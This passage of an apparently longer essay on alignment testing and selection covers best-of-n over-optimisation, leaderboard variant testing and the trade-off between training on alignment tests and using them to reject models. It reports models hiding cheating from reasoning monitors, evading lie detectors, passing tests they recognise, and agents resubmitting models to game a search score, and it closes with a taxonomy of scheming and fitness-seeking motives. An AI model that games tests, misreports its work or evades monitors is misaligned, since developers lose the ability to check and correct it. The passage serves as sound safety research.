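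The last three steps repeat for up to 20 rounds with η = 0.1, and the models' weights never change. Suppose an agent has two candidate answers with internal utilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and at first submits each half the time. If it comes first in all 20 rounds, the totals reach 15 and 5, and it submits the more common answer 73% of the time. If it always comes last, it submits that answer 27% of the time.

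As printed, the rule applies the rank of the submitted answer to all of the agent's candidates. So when an agent wins first place with its rarer answer, the rule makes its more common answer more likely. The proofs seem to use a different rule, based on what each candidate would have earned in that round, which would require the principal to rank answers that no agent submitted.

The main theorem compares several agents with a single agent that has the same total number of candidates. When everyone plays their best response to everyone else, the principal does at least as well with several agents. This requires three assumptions:

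- An agent never submits an answer if it has another that is at least as good for both itself and the principal, and strictly better for one of them.
- All agents generate equally many candidates, of equal quality on average.
- The principal's utility and each agent's utility are not negatively correlated.

A second part of the theorem shows that the principal can get the best of all the candidates if its utilities are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and agents will accept a small enough loss. But for three agents, the formula allows that loss to be as large as 1.35, on a scale only 2 wide. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the agents' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium over many rounds. After 20 rounds with three agents and 16 candidates each, one term in their 95% error bound is about 5, so the bound is not useful for judging the experiments.

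Those experiments tested three small open models on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The rStar method searches through possible solutions and uses a second model to check them.

| Test | Principal alone | Majority of 16 samples | rStar | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 10.2 | 13.2 | 33.0 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K | 33.5 | 62.8 | 57.1 | 64.3 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.6 | 24.1 | 22.8 | 24.6 |

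ALIGN came first on every test, but by only 0.5 to 1.8 points. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gains over rStar were larger, at 1.3 to 10.3 points, when Zhu and colleagues used a Llama 2 model as the principal on 300 questions from each benchmark. The method also takes a lot of compute. On GSM8K, the three agents together made about 275 model calls and generated about 490,000 tokens per question before the principal ranked anything.

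These results all measure accuracy, and on a mathematics problem the agents and the principal have little reason to favour different answers. Even so, the correlation between their utilities averaged only 0.16 to 0.51, depending on the agent and the test, and was positive on 66–93% of problems. A misaligned agent's utility could correlate negatively with the principal's, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. Zhu and colleagues warn that such agents tend to submit answers that harm the principal.

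## How strongly to select

After choosing an evaluator, a developer has to decide how strongly to select on its scores. Selection is mild when the developer takes the best of ten candidates and extreme when they take the best of ten thousand. In the earlier example with ten invented models, the top scorer was worse than a random pick, but that was a single case. Whether stronger selection helps on average depends on the kind of errors in the scores.

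### Independent, bell-curve errors

Suppose each candidate's score S is its true value V plus an error E. The two are independent, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They contribute to the sum in exactly the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it, and a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for errors that average zero is:

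E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, the highest of 100 about 2.51, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.24. These scores have a variance of 2, so the winner's expected score is √2 times the corresponding figure, and its expected true value is half its expected score.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | True value with a perfect evaluator |
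|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

More candidates always help here, but each tenfold increase helps less than the last. The winner's score also overstates its true value by more as the number of candidates grows, from 1.1 points with ten to 2.3 with 1,000. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this overstatement to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

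The calculation simplifies to mₙ · ρ · σ, where mₙ is the average highest of n standard normal draws, ρ is the correlation between score and true value, and σ is the standard deviation of the true values. In the table, ρ is about 0.71. Selecting from ten candidates with ρ = 0.9 yields an average gain of 1.4σ, while selecting from 100 with ρ = 0.5 yields only 1.3σ. A developer with a poor test will often gain more from improving it than from training more models.

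### A few enormous errors

Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug that adds 20 points to its score, and these candidates are otherwise average. A pool of ten contains at least one about 1% of the time, a pool of 100 about 10%, and a pool of 1,000 about 63%. Whenever one is present, it wins. The winner's expected true value is still 1.1 with ten candidates, but 1.6 with 100 and only 1.0 with 1,000. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), best-of-n can return only what the model already produces, so whether it finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws.

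A heavy-tailed error is worse than this bug, because there is always a rarer and larger error to find. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows. If the true value and the error follow the same bell curve, a total of 10 most likely comes from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, since two moderately unusual draws are far more likely than one extreme one. If only the error is heavy-tailed, a very high total most likely comes from an ordinary true value and an extreme error.

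*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a developer who accepts any candidate that scores above a threshold, and proves what happens as the threshold rises without limit. If the score's error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of an accepted candidate falls back to that of an unselected one. If the error's tail is light enough instead, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of an accepted candidate keeps rising with the threshold.

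Kwa and colleagues also showed that a drift penalty, like the one Coste and colleagues used in training, can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model can earn an arbitrarily high average score by occasionally giving a greatly overrated response, which adds very little to the penalty because it happens so rarely. Capping the score each response can receive would prevent this.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked safer than this. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary chatbot responses roughly followed a bell curve. A search for overrated text found a string that scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the chatbot would practically never have written it. However, the researchers expect real errors to depend on true value, and warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

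### Errors that depend on the candidate

If r is the correlation between true value and error, the bell-curve rule becomes

E[V | S = s] = s · (σ_V² + rσ_Vσ_E) / (σ_V² + σ_E² + 2rσ_Vσ_E)

where σ_V and σ_E are the standard deviations of true value and error. This is negative when r is below −σ_V/σ_E. If errors vary twice as much as true values, for example, any correlation below −0.5 makes high scorers worse than average. This could happen if the models that put the most effort into looking careful did the least checking. The best of 1,000 would then be worse than the best of ten, with no extreme errors at all.

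The derivation fails completely if a candidate can recognise the test and give whatever answer scores best. The error in its score is then as large as it needs to be for the candidate to be selected. A larger pool is more likely to contain such a candidate, just as it was more likely to contain one that exploited the bug.

### When true reward falls

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured over-selection in 2022. They used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people, as Coste and colleagues did later. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then selected answers with a small model and checked the winners with the large one.

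They measured how far selection had moved the system from its original behaviour by the KL divergence, which for best-of-n depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the true gain from best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone by d = α/β. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain is then 0.83 with ten candidates, peaks at 1.0 with about 150, and falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. The curve is fairly flat around the peak, so a developer who misses the best n by a factor of a few loses little. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

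Larger reward models and more training data both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent, normally distributed errors could never make the true reward fall, so the decline they saw must have had another cause.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of training data. In their model, the gain can't exceed roughly

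σ√(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once data is the limit, doubling the gain takes about the fourth power of the data, for example a trillion comparisons instead of 1,000. Extra selection beyond what the data supports risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

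In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, the square root of log M explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gains. Plain log M did about as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that gains grow slowly. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences.

### Best-of-n since 2025

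Newer work has explained the decline for problems with right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a few extra candidates help and very many hurt. With bell curves, the turning point is around

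n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, c stands for correct and w for wrong. Suppose the means are 1 and 0, and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have one of 1.5, n* is about 7. If theirs is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A difference in spread that would be hard to see in a small sample therefore decides how many candidates are safe.

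Yano and colleagues use this formula to stop sampling early without knowing which answers are right. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the higher-scoring one belongs to the correct answers, so it would not detect it if the evaluator scored wrong answers higher on average.

The decline can be severe in practice. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model generate n answers to each question, with n up to 512, and a reward model pick one. They then added a penalty for unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted more from a new answer's score when the network's prediction error was larger. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

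| Test | Reward model | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty helped on every test. But on the last two, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, so the penalty helped partly because the reward model was poor. Typicality is also a doubtful guide to alignment, because if most members of a population share a fault, the typical answer has it too.

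In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n eventually degrades with an imperfect reward model, and designed a rule that doesn't. Their rule accepts candidates at random in a way that limits how far the result can drift from the model's usual answers. Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative, because it penalises all unusual answers equally. Huang and colleagues also proved that the reward model's error and how often the original model produces good answers limit how close any selection rule can get to the best answers.

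*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that best-of-n can perform optimally when judged by win rate, which is how often its answer beats an alternative. Win rate may be the right standard for chat quality, but it's less suitable for safety because it counts a catastrophic answer and one slightly worse than the alternative as the same loss.

Khalaf and colleagues instead pick each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a large one approaches best-of-n. They tune n or λ on examples with known true rewards. They present a theorem that true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, which would make the best setting easy to find. The theorem is too general as stated, because true reward can rise, fall and rise again if quality is high among middling scorers, low above them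 and high again at the very top.

### When the score has little to do with alignment

All these methods assume that the score has some connection to what the developer wants. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied a case where that connection was mostly missing. Consistency training teaches a model to agree with itself. In one version, the model writes three answers to each prompt and trains on the one it is most confident in.

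Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned open models to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults, and applied seven kinds of consistency training to them. For methods that choose the top-scoring answer, they proved that the effect on misalignment depends on η(s), the share of answers with score s that are misaligned. If η rises with s, selection makes misalignment more common, and choosing from more candidates makes it worse. Selection reduces misalignment if η falls with s, and has no effect on it if η is constant.

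The measured curves were nearly flat. In one case, Africa and Mani sorted answers into ten groups by score, and the misaligned share ranged only from 47% to 56%. If that share changed steadily across the groups, choosing the best of three answers would change the misalignment rate by about 2 percentage points, and choosing from more answers could change it by at most about 5.

Yet alignment often changed much more than that. Training a Llama model on single, unselected answers reduced its reward hacking by 17 or 22 points, depending on the method. Choosing among up to 16 answers did no better or only slightly better. Africa and Mani think most of the change came from training the model on its own output, regardless of which answers were used, but they don't claim to have a full causal explanation.

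Only 25% of runs reduced sycophancy, compared with 63% for reward hacking. Training on one unselected answer lowered sycophancy by 0.7 points on average, while training on the most confident of three answers raised it by 4.2. This is decent evidence that selection caused the increase. Choosing answers with a separate reward model also increased sycophancy. The increase was large in the base versions of Llama and almost absent in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani did not test models that scheme.

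Before training more candidates, a developer can check for this by carefully evaluating a few existing ones from each part of the score range to see whether the high scorers behave better. If they don't, selecting harder on that score wastes computing at best.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Developers also select among whole models, and public leaderboards give them a reason to. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private variants there before releasing one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for image tasks.

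Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper's simulated gains from private testing are inconsistent. It gives about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

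LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of model quality and that the two copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. It estimates that testing 50 variants inflates the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and says the effect fades as new votes arrive. It adds that any developer may test variants and that helping developers find their best model is good.

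LMArena is right about the margins of error, but picking the highest-scoring copy still inflates its score. The copies' margins were about 21 points each way. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. LMArena's smaller estimate is also plausible, because more votes reduce the noise.

The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies ignored the main point, that companies could test dozens of models and choose which scores to publish. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score and limit private variants, for instance to three at a time. LMArena instead planned to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove the label once the released model had 2,000 fresh votes.

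New votes correct for luck, but they come from the same kind of voter. If a variant won by flattering people, as the GPT-4o update did, new voters will probably like it too.

### Comparing the remedies

The simplest way to limit over-selection is to use fewer candidates. Another way is to pick at random from the top fraction of a larger pool, which researchers call quantilization. The table shows both methods for the example in which one candidate in 1,000 exploits a bug.

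| Rule | True value if there is no bug | Chance of picking an exploiter | True value with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 1.0 |
| Best of 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| Best of 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| Random from the top 1% of 1,000 | 1.9 | 10% | 1.7 |
| Random from the top 10% of 1,000 | 1.2 | 1% | 1.2 |

Quantilization picks at random from the top fraction q of candidates, which limits the risk of a disastrous pick without any assumptions about the errors. Any kind of candidate is at most 1/q times as likely to be picked as it would be in a purely random pick, so if a random pick is disastrous with probability p, the risk is at most p/q. Best-of-n has a similar limit of np. For the same limit, quantilization gets a slightly higher true value but needs a much larger pool, which is practical for chatbot answers but usually not for whole models.

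The guarantee depends on the base rate of dangerous candidates. If 0.1% of candidates are dangerous, picking from the top 10% keeps the risk to at most 1%. If 30% are dangerous, the limit is above 100%, so there is no guarantee.

Softened best-of-n offers less protection against huge errors than quantilization, which gives every candidate in the top group the same chance of selection. Under softened best-of-n, a candidate's chance rises with its score. In the pool of 1,000 with λ = 0.5, a single exploiter with its 20-point bonus would usually have a better than 90% chance of selection.

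A fixed pass mark works much like quantilization. In this example, picking at random among candidates that score above 1.8 is about the same as picking at random from the top 10%. A pass mark can also reject the whole pool, which helps when every candidate is bad. But if a developer keeps raising it, the result on heavy-tailed errors eventually applies.

Rescoring the winner on a fresh test corrects the estimate of how good it is. In the simple case with 1,000 candidates and no bug, the winner's score should fall from about 4.6 to 2.3. Rescoring several top candidates also improves the choice itself. With 100 candidates, averaging two tests with independent errors raises the winner's expected true value from 1.8 to 2.0, and giving the second test only to the ten best gets nearly all of that gain. But the fresh test needs different weaknesses from the first, because a model that exploits a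 bug will win again if both tests have it.

In PBT, mild selection in each round can add up to strong selection over a run. Under truncation selection, a lineage that stays at the top can double in size each round at first, and could fill a population of 40 in about seven rounds. Repeated scoring averages out luck, but a quirk that always raises the test score spreads every round, so a developer has more reason to vary the test between rounds than to repeat it.

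## Using an alignment test to reject models or to train them

A developer can rescore a winning model on a fresh test only if that test hasn't already been used in training. So for every alignment test, the developer must choose whether to keep it for rejecting finished models or train models to pass it. Matt MacDermott, who came up with the comparison of Alice and Bob looking for a French speaker, argued in March 2025 that these two uses have very different results. His argument also has a numerical version.

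### Rejecting models that fail

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, most of them bad. A model trained with a random idea from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. For 1,000 models, the expected results are:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned (100) | 90 | 10 |
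| Misaligned (900) | 90 | 810 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned. So if the developer discards each model that fails and trains another with a new random idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developer has to train about 5.6 models on average to get one that passes.

Bayes' rule gives the result for any other numbers:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

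The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. It raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:9 to 1:1. MacDermott acknowledges that the real numbers may be much worse. With a base rate of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds rise only from 1:99 to 2:99, so an accepted model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

Rejecting models can also be too expensive. A developer who can afford to train only three models has a 45% chance that at least one passes. If all three fail and the developer releases one anyway, that model has about a 1% chance of being aligned, which is lower than the chance for an untested model.

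### Adding more tests

A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Passing it multiplies the odds by nine again, to 9:1, so a model that passes both tests has a 90% chance of being aligned. The developer now has to train about 11 models for each one it accepts.

Now suppose that 5% of misaligned models pass every test, perhaps because they can tell when someone is testing them. If the overall pass rate is still 10%, the other misaligned models pass each test about 5.3% of the time.

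| Tests passed | Chance of alignment if mistakes are independent | If 5% of misaligned models pass every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 63% |
| 3 | 99% | 62% |

In the last column, the third test slightly lowers the share of aligned models, because it rejects a tenth of the remaining aligned models and hardly any of the misaligned ones. Even a perfect set of tests, which rejected no aligned models and all the misaligned ones except those that tests can't catch, would only bring the share to 69%. To do better, the developer needs a training process that produces fewer misaligned models that tests can't catch.

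### Training models to pass

MacDermott then assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that for every misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same parameters that passes and is still misaligned. If the developer includes a penalty for failing the test in the training loss, gradient descent only has to make a small change to the parameters to turn the first model into the second. The 810 misaligned models that would have failed now pass, and so do the ten aligned ones. All 1,000 models pass and 100 of them are aligned, so a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being aligned. MacDermott presents this outcome as likely but not proven, since nobody can be sure how a penalty would change training.

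This result assumes that all 810 models learn to hide their misalignment. If training instead made about 400 of them aligned, half of all models would be aligned. That is as good as rejection, and it requires training one model instead of an average of 5.6. People who disagree about training on alignment tests mostly disagree about how many of these models it would make aligned.

### Altering and retesting models

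Many population methods fall between using a test to reject models and using it to train them. They test models, copy or alter them, and test again. Copying alone does no harm. If half of the passing models are aligned and every failing model copies a random passing one, then on average half of the copies are aligned too. Altering models is harmful because it produces new candidates that are close to the ones that just failed.

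Suppose the developer keeps the models that pass and slightly alters the rest before retesting them. Each alteration has a 20% chance of making a failing model pass without changing whether it is aligned. It also has a 1% chance of making a misaligned model aligned, in which case it passes too. After one round, only 28% of the passing models are aligned. If the developer continues until every model passes, the figure falls to 14%. This result is almost as bad as training against the test, even though the developer computed no gradients and used the test only to accept or reject finished models.

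Ranking models by a numerical score probably speeds this up, because a ranking favours every small improvement, including at hiding faults, while a pass mark gives no credit to a model that almost passes. MacDermott acknowledges that developers normally use earlier test scores to decide what to try next. He thinks this overfits much less than gradient descent does, which is usually true for ordinary performance tests but less clear for a long automated search.

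### When ideas fail together

MacDermott's calculation assumes that each training idea has an independent 10% chance of working. One of his readers objected that the ideas may instead succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the developer keeps trying ideas until a model passes the test, one eventually will, whether or not the ideas work. The accepted model then has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as with no test.

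The number of rejections is informative, however. After k failures followed by a pass, the odds that the passing model is aligned are (1/9)ᵏ. This gives a 50% chance of alignment for a model that passes on the first attempt, 10% after one failure, and about 1% after two. If the ideas were fully independent and the base rate were known, earlier failures would make no difference. Reality is probably somewhere between these two cases, so a developer who has rejected 20 models should trust the twenty-first less than a model that passed first time.

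A longer reply on the Alignment Forum suggests using failures to learn which ideas are bad, instead of only discarding the models. Suppose one idea in ten always produces aligned models and the others never do. The developer trains five models with each idea and accepts the idea only if at least four pass. A good idea is accepted 92% of the time and a bad one about one time in 2,200, so an accepted idea is more than 99% likely to be good. The developer has to train about 54 models for each idea accepted, which might be practical with small models but not with large ones.

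This only works if models trained with the same bad idea don't all fool the test for the same reason. If one bad idea in ten produces models that always pass, the chance that an accepted idea is good falls back to about 50%.

### Which tests to use in training

Developers already train on rough proxies for alignment when they reward language models for answers that a person or an AI judge considers good, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes. They can't easily avoid this altogether, so they have to decide which proxies to train on and which to keep for testing.

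Bayes' rule applies here too, as long as the base rate and likelihood ratio describe the models that the new training produces. Training on a test will usually lower its likelihood ratio but may also raise the base rate. If the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1, the base rate has to rise from 10% to 50% to compensate.

The longer reply on the Alignment Forum argues that training on even a crude alignment test could push a model in a good direction early on, when the model may be too weak to fake its answers and its values may still be forming. By the end of training, a capable model could pass the test whatever its values, so the developer would lose little by having used it earlier. This is plausible, but it depends on early values lasting through the rest of training, which nobody has established for large models.

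Training on several different tests at once may also make evasion harder. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, to hide flaws in code. One monitor read only the code, and another also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past either monitor alone, but not both together.

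The same post describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning kept cheating at coding tasks but stopped mentioning it. The monitor could not see the model's actions, and the commenter Josh Levy argued that this made it easier for the model to hide its intention than to stop cheating.

### Lie detectors in training

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI tested how much the details of training matter. They used about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted facts in the prompt. They trained a detector on 5% of these examples to recognise lies from a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They then used the detector to help label the rest, and trained small Llama models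 on the labels.

The simulated labellers liked lies unless the detector flagged them. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth earned 1, and a detected lie earned −1. Suppose the detector catches a share t of lies, and a model can't predict which ones. A lie then earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is less than 1 whenever t is above one third. Even a mediocre detector should therefore make honesty the better policy, unless the model learns which lies the detector misses.

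When models generated their own answers during training and received a score for each, those trained with detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies lied in over 85% of their answers. A model trained the same way with a detector that caught 95% of lies lied in only 8% of its answers.

Models also lied less under two other conditions. Those that learned from fixed pairs of answers, without trying out their own, had little opportunity to explore what the detector missed, and they lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. A strong penalty for drifting from an honest starting model reduced lying almost to zero, even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. With a weak penalty, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies.

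These results are evidence that training on a misalignment detector does not always fail, but developers of leading models would not necessarily choose the conditions that produced honesty. Cundy and Gleave note that developers now tend to use weaker drift penalties when training models to reason. They also expect larger models to need fewer examples to find a detector's weaknesses. Their own models were already fairly honest before the experiment, which probably helped.

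The detector also read the activations of the original model rather than those of the model in training, so the model in training could evade it only by changing its wording. A follow-up by FAR.AI, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, used coding tasks on which models learned to cheat. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that some of these models changed their activations to avoid detection, while others wrote justifications for the cheating. A strong drift penalty combined with a large enough penalty for detected cheating again produced honest models.

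### A search over training methods

Developers can also use alignment tests to choose between training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection (following instructions hidden in a document or tool output). An earlier version, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, had the more confident title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

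For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and received scores from a separate evaluator. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code, so the process was much closer to repeated selection and alteration than to plain rejection.

The search score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

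share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 50% to 75% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so no method could win by neglecting one. For example, a method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero.

Chen and colleagues divided their tests by how much each one influenced the search.

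| Test | What it decided | Use for each fault |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | Which methods led the ranking | About 150 scored methods |
| One held-out benchmark | Which of the leading methods to test further | One choice at the end |
| Petri, an automated audit | Nothing | Final test only |

The agents knew the names of the search benchmarks but never saw their questions, and nobody told them that the held-out benchmark existed. In a Petri audit, another AI model invents new situations and talks with the model under test. A judge then rates the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

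The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults. On Petri, the chosen methods did better than no training for almost every fault and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the search found more than tricks for particular benchmarks. However, the auditor and judge were Claude models, like the agents, and may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

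Searching on a single benchmark worked much less well. When one team of agents used only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method widened the gap by 12% on one and closed 2% of it on the other. Three larger searches on single jailbreak benchmarks, which measure whether a model gives in to disguised harmful requests, also produced almost no improvement elsewhere. None of these searches used gradients from the benchmark, so choosing methods by their scores was enough to overfit.

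The highest scores brought little extra safety, even with several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking for two faults. Lower Petri ratings indicate greater safety.

| Position in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
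| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two faults are too few to show whether the gains level off. But nothing in the figures suggests that a developer who stopped halfway would have lost much.

The study has other weaknesses. The winning score is the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, so it is probably too high. This also favors the agents in a comparison with 28 human researchers who could not revise their ideas. The check for lost capabilities was loose enough to miss drops of around ten points, and all ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

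In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Unlike in the main study, Petri scores also guided the search, so the 65% is weaker evidence of alignment than the main study's audits.

The study also covered only faults that benchmarks can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research can look convincing but contain systematic errors that nobody notices. Developers would then be wrongly confident that a model is aligned, whereas they would at least know that a search had failed if it found nothing.

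### Dividing tests between search and acceptance

Suppose a developer has two independent tests like MacDermott's and can use each one either to train models or to reject them. In the worst case, training on one test only teaches models to hide faults from that test, and the base rate stays at 10%. In better cases, training raises the base rate.

| Use of the two tests | Base rate after training | Chance that an accepted model is aligned | Models trained per acceptance |
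|---|---|---|---|
| Reject with both | 10% | 90% | 11.1 |
| Train on one, reject with the other | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train on one, reject with the other | 30% | 79% | 2.9 |
| Train on one, reject with the other | 50% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Train on both | Unknown | Same as the base rate | 1 |

Training on one test can therefore be a good choice when models are expensive. Training on both is much riskier, because the developer has no way left to find out whether it worked. The middle rows also assume that learning to fool the first test doesn't make a model better at fooling the second. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues more generally that a reserved test is useful to the extent that its failures differ from those of the tests used in training.

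Tests for the search should take few resources to run, because the developer will run them hundreds of times, and they should be varied, because methods found with a single benchmark hardly transferred. For acceptance, the developer should reserve tests that measure something the search tests didn't. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Bronson Schoen, who argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning, and then its activations. A developer who trains on the activations and stops seeing bad behaviour may only have taught the model to disguise its activations, and has nothing further to check. This is a good reason to use tests of outward behaviour in the search and keep at least some tests of reasoning and activations for the end.

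Choosing among the finalists requires a separate test, as in the automated search, because this choice also inflates the winner's score. The developer should set the pass mark for the acceptance test before seeing any results, and report how many models have taken it. If ten misaligned models each independently have a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes.

The developer also has to decide in advance what to do if the model fails. Adjusting it until it passes turns the acceptance test into another search test, and in the example with repeated alterations this lowered the chance of alignment from 50% to 14%. A developer who wants to repair the model needs another unused test for the repaired version. Otherwise it is better to discard the model and start again with a different training idea, even though that requires another full training run.

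## When selection favours models that only appear aligned

Some of the worked examples in the last section used an assumed number of misaligned models that pass every test. In practice, that number depends on which motives training and selection favour, and models with quite different motives can get the same score.

### Motives that earn the same score

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model as a way to think about this. Training strengthens some cognitive patterns, the parts of a model's internal processing that influence what it does, and weakens others. To predict a model's motives, Mallen and Shlegeris ask which patterns would do most to get themselves selected through the actions they cause.

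They draw the consequences of those actions as a causal graph. A simplified version looks like this:

the work passes the checks → the model gets a high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the model in deployment → the model gains long-term power

Deployment here means actual use after training. A pattern directed at any point along this chain will survive as long as it gets the model through the middle.

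| Motive | What the model wants | Why it scores well | What it may do in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | What the developer intended | Good behaviour earns points | The same as in training |
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or being selected | The score is its goal, or leads to it | Good work only where someone might check |
| Scheming | Something later, such as long-term power | It has to be selected first | Undermine oversight once that seems safe |
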